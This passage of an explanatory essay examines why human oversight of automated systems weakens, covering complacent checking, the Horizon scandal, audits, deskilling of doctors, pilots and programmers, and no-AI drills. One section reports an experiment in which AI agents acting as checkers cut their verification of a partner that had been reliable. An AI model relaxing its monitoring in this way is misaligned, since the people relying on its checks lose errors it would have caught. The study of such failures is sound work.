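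Some of the misses also seem easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that people often miss rare targets because they respond too quickly, and that they catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. An "undo" button could help a screener who saw a knife and pressed the wrong key. But everyone in these experiments was searching for the target. The button would not help users who accept an AI's answer without reading it, and they are probably the bigger problem.

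### Does better AI make people try less?

A user may also decide that checking is not worth the effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who sees an AI's signal about a candidate and works out the chance that the candidate is good. She can act on that probability or spend effort C to find out for certain. She checks only if the probability lies between C and 1 − C, because outside that range a mistake is too unlikely to justify the effort. A more accurate AI leaves her in that range less often, so she checks less.

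The table below applies Dell'Acqua's formula to invented numbers. Half of the candidates are good, and the burden of checking equals a fifth of the value of a correct decision (C = 0.2).

| AI's accuracy on its own | Candidates she checks | AI errors she catches | Her final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 89% | 96% | 1.5% |
| 75% | 60% | 84% | 4.0% |
| 85% | 32% | 73% | 4.1% |
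| 95% | 9% | 63% | 1.8% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 85%, the recruiter makes more mistakes, because her checking falls off faster than the AI's errors do. Only a very accurate AI makes up for the lost checking. Checking less is still reasonable from her point of view, because the effort each better AI saves her matters more to her than the added mistakes, but her employer and the candidates might disagree.

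The result depends on the assumption that checking always reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua made it to keep the mathematics simple and acknowledges it is unrealistic. If checkers are often wrong, replacing their judgement with a better AI's does much less harm.

Dell'Acqua then tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. He hired them online and paid their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each person had scored. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a perfect one, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters learned the right answers for the first 12 applications. The results come from the other 32, which had no feedback,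 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 85% AI followed its recommendations more often and spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. They also judged applications less accurately, but the difference was statistically significant only when the score accounted for their confidence in each decision, not when it measured only whether they chose correctly.

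Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out what the paper's results imply for the share of correct decisions.

| Recruiters' AI | AI's accuracy on its own | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% |

These figures suggest that the recruiters were not simply accepting the AI's advice. Recruiters with the better AI scored nearly 11 points below it, so they must have rejected correct advice far more often than wrong advice. They would have done better by following it every time. Recruiters with the weaker AI rejected correct and wrong advice roughly equally often.

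Collins also points out that the recruiters were told the company was "very pleased" with one AI and "pleased" with the other, so the wording may have mattered more than the AIs' accuracy. He doubts that the difference in the recruiters' accuracy would replicate, but thinks the difference in their time and effort is more likely to. The experiment therefore seems to be reasonable evidence that people put less work into checking a system they believe is better, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse.

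Dell'Acqua tested simple prediction algorithms, but experiments with recent chatbots give no reason to expect users to be better at noticing errors. Jones and colleagues found that people who were not told the right answers followed an always-wrong model at least as often as an always-right one.

### Fewer visible failures, more missed ones

An invented example shows what could happen when a system improves, people use it more and they check it less.

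| | Early system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| Errors | 500 | 500 |
| Share of errors that somebody notices | 80% | 20% |
| Errors noticed | 400 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 100 | 400 |
| Error rate that people see | 4% | 0.1% |

The number of errors stays the same, but visible failures fall to a quarter and missed ones quadruple. People also underestimate the system's failure rate by more. The early system fails 1.25 times as often as it seems to, and the later one five times as often. Someone who knows only about the visible errors would think the system had become 40 times more reliable, when it had become ten times more reliable.

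The later system is still safer for any one decision. Over 10,000 decisions, it would make 50 errors and people would miss 40 of them, compared with the 100 they missed before. The total number of missed errors rises only because people use the later system ten times as much. The example is a reason not to expect visible failures to reveal how much harm is going unseen, but it doesn't justify keeping the worse system.

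The outcome depends heavily on how far the detection rate falls. A drop from 80% to 20% is close to the pessimistic end of the evidence. Wolfe's searchers still found 70% of rare tools. If people noticed errors in the later system at that rate, they would see 350 of its 500 errors, and visible failures would barely decline. The detection rate of players who hunted for ultra-rare items was much closer to 20%. People who do not search at all could do worse than either group.

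Missed errors can also increase trust, because users may count them as successes. The later system gives users 400 of these false successes and only 100 warnings.

### When a person takes the blame

Noticing a bad outcome does not help if people blame it on someone who did nothing wrong. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across the United Kingdom. Most of these branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed managers who had to make up any shortfall between the cash they held and the amount Horizon recorded. If Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery twice, the branch would appear to be £8,000 short, and no search would find the missing money because it had never existed.

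Many subpostmasters noticed that something was wrong, and some called the Post Office's helpline repeatedly. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as the subpostmasters' debts, and often as theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures. Others lost their businesses, homes or savings paying back money they had never taken.

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the public inquiry and published the first volume of its report in July 2025. He concluded that the scandal may have driven at least 13 people to suicide. He also found that the Post Office kept insisting Horizon's data was accurate, even though Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the system could make mistakes.

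The Post Office deferred to Horizon even though it was ordinary software, not AI. Post Office auditors visited branches, counted the cash and compared it with Horizon's total. This checked the subpostmaster but assumed that the software was right.

Each wrongful conviction also protected the software's reputation. An error that should have counted against Horizon was recorded as a subpostmaster's dishonesty, so the system appeared more reliable and the next subpostmaster's denial less believable.

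English law made this easier. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, just as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Subpostmasters therefore had to raise doubts about a system whose fault records the Post Office and Fujitsu held.

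To judge whether a shortfall is theft, a court needs to compare how often the software errs with how often people steal. Neither the software's general reliability nor a presumption that computers work provides that comparison. Imagine 10,000 branches, with software that creates a large false shortfall in 0.5% of them each year and managers who steal a large sum in 0.25%. The software would be right about 99.5% of branches, but it would cause 50 of the 75 large shortfalls, so two out of three accused managers would be innocent.

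A different rule might not have been enough to prevent the convictions. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them in 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A prosecutor who hides evidence of bugs could probably also have produced a witness to vouch for the system. Reform has been slow. A High Court judge confirmed Horizon's defects in December 2019, and Parliament cleared most of those convicted in 2024. The presumption was still the law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice started to collect evidence on whether to change it.

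### Do people blame whoever they can see?

Recent experiments test a milder version of the problem, in which an expert works with an AI and a member of the public sees only the result and part of the process. In an experiment published in September, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a patient's leg for a blood clot. The technician either made two mistakes and corrected them or made none. Some technicians worked alone with a reference book, while others had an AI that either monitored the scan automatically or helped when asked. Every scan ended successfully.

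The researchers combined these results with data from their earlier study, *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), which had 157 participants and involved an academic adviser helping plan a student's courses. Across both experiments, 219 people saw an expert who had AI support. The expert's errors lowered their ratings on all three questions about trust in the expert, but had no detectable effect on their trust in the AI.

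In the medical experiment, people rated trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. When the AI monitored the scan automatically, they rated the technician at 6.18 without errors and 5.54 with errors, and the AI at 5.14 without errors and 5.36 with errors.

Kim and colleagues caution that they did not test whether the effect on trust in the human was larger than the effect on trust in the AI. Finding a clear effect on only one of them does not show that the two effects differ. They also designed the AI to be right every time, so participants had no reason to trust it less. If anything, participants had a reason to trust it more because it had caught the expert's mistakes, but their trust in it did not clearly rise in the advising study.

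The experiments suggest that people hold an error against the person they see making it, even when the work turns out well, but they don't show people blaming a human for a machine's error. In the Horizon case, the public saw a subpostmaster with missing cash and could not see a faulty transaction record. A patient whose doctor passes on an AI's wrong reading might likewise trust the doctor less and the AI as much as before. To find out, researchers would need to rerun the experiment with an AI that makes the mistake and an expert who passes it on.

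### Who else could notice?

People harmed by a mistake can also find errors, because they often know things that the user does not. Subpostmasters knew they had not stolen anything, and several told their stories to the magazine Computer Weekly in 2009. A group of 555 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, won the High Court ruling of 2019. They exposed the software's faults without help from the organisation that relied on it, but the ruling came 20 years after the software was introduced.

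Other victims never find out about the error. For example, a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. Someone who is overpaid benefits, meanwhile, has little reason to complain. Systems that make such errors will look more reliable than they are, however alert the public becomes.

Audits can find errors that hurt nobody in particular, even when they check only a small share of decisions. The later system in the example made 500 errors in 100,000 decisions. If auditors checked 1,000 of those decisions at random against independent evidence, they would expect to find five errors. If the true error rate were the visible 0.1%, they would expect to find one, and the chance of finding five or more would be about 0.4%. The audit would leave nearly all of the errors in place, but it would show that people were missing most of them. This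 works only if the evidence is independent, and the Post Office's audits lacked independent evidence.

Auditors who look for rare errors can miss them too. One remedy is to plant known errors among the real cases and tell reviewers whether they caught them. In laboratory experiments where people searched for letters, planted targets with feedback reduced misses, and they helped more when they more often matched the target people were missing. A hospital that planted only one kind of AI error might train its staff to find mainly that kind.

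Comparing an AI's decisions with a rival system's can make errors easier to find. If a second AI also made 500 errors in the same 100,000 yes-or-no decisions, independently of the first, the two would disagree in about 995 cases. Staff would have to review only those cases, about 1% of the total, and the first AI would be wrong in half of them, so staff would largely avoid having to search for rare errors.

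But AI systems often learn from similar data and may make the same mistakes. If the second AI repeated 200 of the first one's errors, comparing their answers would not reveal those 200. Staff might also trust those wrong answers more because both systems gave them. A rival company at least has a commercial reason to look for its competitor's mistakes, much as opposing lawyers had a reason to look for fake citations.

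### Can AI agents do the checking?

AI checkers don't tire, but they may still check a partner less if it has been reliable. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) tested this in a game where four AI agents had to escape from a room by assembling a four-part password. Each agent knew the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. It could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle or rely on the teammate's answer. An agent that submitted a wrong password died, and if no agent submitted a password, the game eliminated one at random.

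Three of the agents ran on the same AI model. Chen scripted the fourth, which either gave correct answers throughout or failed at set times. The other agents could only infer its errors, for instance from conflicting answers. The table shows the average number of checks per game, counting checks on any teammate.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Partner always right | Partner wrong once, in the first game |
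|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six models checked more after one early failure than they did with a partner that was always right. Opus and Sonnet also checked more when failures came after trust had formed. When the partner was right for three games and then failed twice, Opus made 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, both more than with a reliable partner. It is hard to demonstrate in people that a failure leads to more checking.

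The models used the extra checks differently. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro focused on the partner that had failed, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Claude's suspicion of the partner also lasted longer after two failures in a row than after two spread apart. An AI checker, too, might therefore develop no lasting suspicion of a system whose errors come one at a time.

In the same table, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their partner was always right, much as complacent people do. Chen ran each model only five times with the reliable partner and ten times with each failing one, in a toy game with simple sums, so the exact figures may not carry over to real work.

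A company can erase an AI checker's memory of a partner's good record before every task, which it cannot do with human staff. The agents without memory kept checking at their original rate because every partner was new to them. Such an agent would also forget the partner's failures, so someone else would have to keep a record of them.

Constant checking is not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates more than five times a game whatever their record, and it scored worst in every version of the game. In the versions with a failing partner, 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody submitted a password, and 1% came from submitting a wrong one.

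## Can people take the work back once their skills have faded?

Even if the hotline worker notices that a score looks wrong, blames the tool and opens the family's records, she still has to know how to interpret them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how people who work alongside machines can lose this kind of ability. In the industrial plants Bainbridge wrote about, designers automate as much of the job as they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong. The operator keeps the hardest part of the job but loses the everyday practice that would prepare her for it.

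The operator also has to take over when the plant is probably behaving strangely. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that former experts who had only been monitoring might perform like novices. If the readings then swung, these operators would find it hard to tell whether the cause was a fault in the plant or their own misjudged adjustments.

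Judging a machine's work also takes skill. People tend to watch a reliable system less closely, but even someone watching attentively has to know what correct behaviour looks like. Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why anyone should side with an operator who disagrees with the computer.

An institution can lose the capacity to do the work even if its staff keep their skills. A county hotline that receives 400 reports a day might employ ten people, who each handle 40 with an AI tool but could handle only 15 without it. If the tool failed, 250 reports a day would go unread even though the workers had kept their skills. The county would have to hire more people, and it would also need searchable records and procedures for who decides what.

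### Which skills do pilots lose?

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how prolonged use of automation affects pilots. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator at three levels of automation. The researchers counted the tasks in which a pilot strayed significantly from the correct speed, altitude or course.

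*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that the pilots had lost proficiency in some cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, while other skills had stayed relatively intact. Bainbridge had expected physical skills to fade too, especially fine control and timing, but the pilots' manual skills held up somewhat better than her argument suggests.

This is discouraging for people who work with AI, because an AI that drafts a brief or scores a report takes over reasoning, the kind of skill that faded among the pilots. But the study had a small sample of 16 pilots, and it compared levels of automation in a simulator rather than following pilots for years as their skills changed.

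### Did AI make doctors worse at finding growths?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

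After the AI was introduced, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

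The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same months could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have found less because they were busier and more tired. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could have lost a skill in three months or had just changed their habits.

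The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of them, also below the earlier 28.4%, although that difference could be chance. Perhaps the patients or the workload had changed, or perhaps the doctors were looking less carefully and the AI made up for only part of what they missed. Doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, but these were too rare for a precise comparison.

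A Norwegian trial gave a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The table shows both studies. The Polish figures count examinations that found an adenoma or cancer, and the Norwegian ones count those that found any polyp of at least 5 mm, so only changes within a row are comparable.

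| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors could still spot abnormalities but had lost the habit of looking for them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Doctors who are used to AI marking abnormalities with a box on the screen may keep waiting for the box when they work without AI.

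The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the question. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. The margin of error is also consistent with a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which could hide a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

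The evidence from medicine is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others. They also pointed to a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that too much automation weakens pilots' manual skills. That finding fits Bainbridge's expectation better than Casner's result does.

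### What if someone never learns the skill?

All the Polish doctors had learned to find growths without AI. A newcomer who has AI from her first day may never learn to, and the best evidence comes from programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) they had not used before. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

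The programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who didn't averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is the skill people most need when they have to check an AI's code.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to solve them alone. How people used the AI seems to have mattered too. Those who had it write code and then worked to understand the result averaged 86% on the quiz, while those who used it in the three least engaged ways averaged between 24% and 39%. But each group was small, and people chose how to use the AI, so the high scorers may have already been more eager to learn.

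More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience. InfoQ (2026) reports an objection by the writer Tom Smykowski that the study shows how AI affects learning something new, not how it affects programmers in general. The objection fairly limits what we can conclude about experts, but it matters less for trainees, because nearly everything is new to them. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what people would know after using the library for a year.

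Most of the junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tended to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error. One expected to "never be as good at programming as someone who grew up without artificial intelligence". Larger surveys are less clear. In *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of respondents named loss of skill as a challenge. Respondents to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026) said that when they used AI, they read documentation less and stepped through code with a debugger less often, but found and fixed bugs about as much as before. All of these findings are self-reported, and people who never learned a skill may not realize they lack it.

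### Why the loss can become permanent

An expert who is out of practice needs a refresher rather than the full training a newcomer needs. None of these studies measured how long a refresher takes. The Norwegian result suggests that experienced doctors may need little or no refresher training after a few months with AI, but it doesn't show what they would need after ten years.

Figures for first-time training are easier to find. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study of trainee doctors whose detection of adenomas improved after more than 140 supervised colonoscopies. The study put the thresholds for adequate detection at 325 colonoscopies in male patients and 539 in female patients. At ten colonoscopies a week, a trainee would take about seven and a half months to reach the first threshold and about a year to reach the second, with an experienced doctor supervising at least some of the procedures.

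Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She also argued that people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they would understand and remember little of it from a classroom. Written instructions therefore can't fully replace experienced operators.

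The hypothetical office below has 30 staff with 30-year careers. One person retires each year, and everyone hired after the AI arrives learns to do the job only with its help.

| Years since the AI arrived | Staff who learned without it | Staff who learned with it | Newcomers per possible teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 30 | 0 | 30 | No teachers left |

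For the first few years, the office could return to its old methods by giving its veterans some practice. By year 25 it would need five rusty veterans to train 25 colleagues while also doing the work. After year 30, nobody in the office could teach the skill or tell whether a trainee had got it right. The office could hire from elsewhere unless the whole profession had adopted AI at about the same time.

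The original workers are replaced much faster where people change jobs often. If a fifth of the staff left each year, regardless of experience, only 11% of the original workers would remain after ten years. The Allegheny tool has been in use for about that long, so the question De-Arteaga and colleagues asked about workers who had never done the job without it is now pressing.

Veterans may also stop teaching long before they retire. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, junior developers no longer needed to ask colleagues how to implement something, because AI answered those questions. They still asked colleagues about business rules and overall system design. If firms also stop investing in human skills, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, there will be even fewer people to learn from.

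The loss of some skills need not be permanent. A laboratory can confirm whether a growth was an adenoma, so doctors could relearn much of what to look for by trial and error, though their mistakes could harm the first patients. Staff at the child welfare hotline rarely get such clear confirmation of whether they were right. AI could train newcomers in both fields, but people who learned from the system they are supposed to check might overlook the same things it does.

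### Which skills are worth keeping?

Some lost skills don't matter much. Few people need to do long division by hand, for example. Van de Sande and colleagues describe what happened in Poland as "skill reallocation". A doctor with AI might spend less effort scanning each frame for growths and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about the growths she finds. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

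People may also be able to judge work they can no longer do. A lawyer who has forgotten how to research a point of law can still look up whether a cited case exists. If most work were like this, people could let the skill of doing it fade and keep only the skill of judging it.

An experiment with 54 computer science students suggests that people who hand more of their programming to AI understand less of the resulting code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had the students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly and let them accept or reject each change. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent built better games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

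Reviewing the agent's changes was therefore a poor substitute for writing the code. Students who already knew more about web programming also understood their code better, whichever AI they used. Yet with the agent, novices' games were as accurate as those of more skilled students, so a manager who looked only at the finished work could not have told who was able to check it.

The problem may be smaller than the questions suggest, since many of them tested students' memory of code that a real reviewer could open and read. The agent's users did not do clearly worse at predicting how a change to a snippet would affect the website, which is closer to what a reviewer does. The skill needed to judge work probably depends on the task. Anyone can check that a link works or a total adds up, but deciding whether a family's records show a child in danger takes much the same knowledge with or without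 a score.

Planned practice is the usual proposal for keeping skills that people seldom use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She knew of one automated plant where operators on the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work or simulations with the AI off, and to measure doctors' performance separately with and without it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that institutions should require similar practice for office workers instead of leaving it to individuals.

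Such practice need not lower detection much. In Norway, inexperienced doctors found larger polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI and 31.9% before they had it. If they switched the AI off for one examination in 20, their average would fall only to about 39.1%. But the whole loss would fall on the patients examined without AI, which is a reason to use simulators where they are good enough.

AI-off days may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without AI after it was introduced. If the AI caused the fall in detection, even that much regular practice did not prevent it. Practice may preserve the ability to find growths without restoring the attention needed to find them. For AI-off days to work, doctors might need to prepare for them or get feedback afterwards.

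### Could the institution run for 72 hours without AI?

One proposal would require institutions to prove they can operate for 72 hours without AI. In a version for chemical plants, each plant would decide in advance which events require switching the AI off, and name the operators who can do so without asking permission. It would hold drills and measure how long staff took to bring the process under safe manual control, how many errors they made, and how many of them had ever taken part in a drill. After a real failure, the AI would at first only give advice when it was brought back, while people kept running the plant.

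A test like this could expose problems that a written plan would not. Staff might find that only the AI's dashboard displayed the safe limits, or that a junior operator had never run the equipment without it. The hotline with ten workers would finish the three days with 750 unread reports, which would show the county that it had too few workers, even if they made every decision well. A drill also gives staff practice, which can rebuild some of the capacity being tested.

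Passing a three-day test would show little about how people handle emergencies, because three days consist mostly of routine work. An emergency that occurs about once a month has only a 10% chance of falling within any given 72 hours, so the organisers would have to stage one. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and suggested training people in general problem-solving strategies instead.

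Three days is also too short to detect a moderate decline in quality. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need more than 800 examinations before the change and another 800 after it. The four Polish centres together did only 648 without AI in three months. A hospital could see every patient on time and pass the test even if its doctors missed a fifth of the growths they would once have found.

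When the AI is switched off, staff have no AI advice to judge, so those who work well alone for three days might still accept wrong advice when the system comes back. To test whether they would, the institution would have to leave the AI on and plant errors in its output.

The result also depends on who is working that week. An institution that knows the date can put its veterans on duty and pass comfortably, even if most of its staff could not do the work. Testing only people hired since the AI arrived would give a much better idea of whether the institution could still pass in 20 years.
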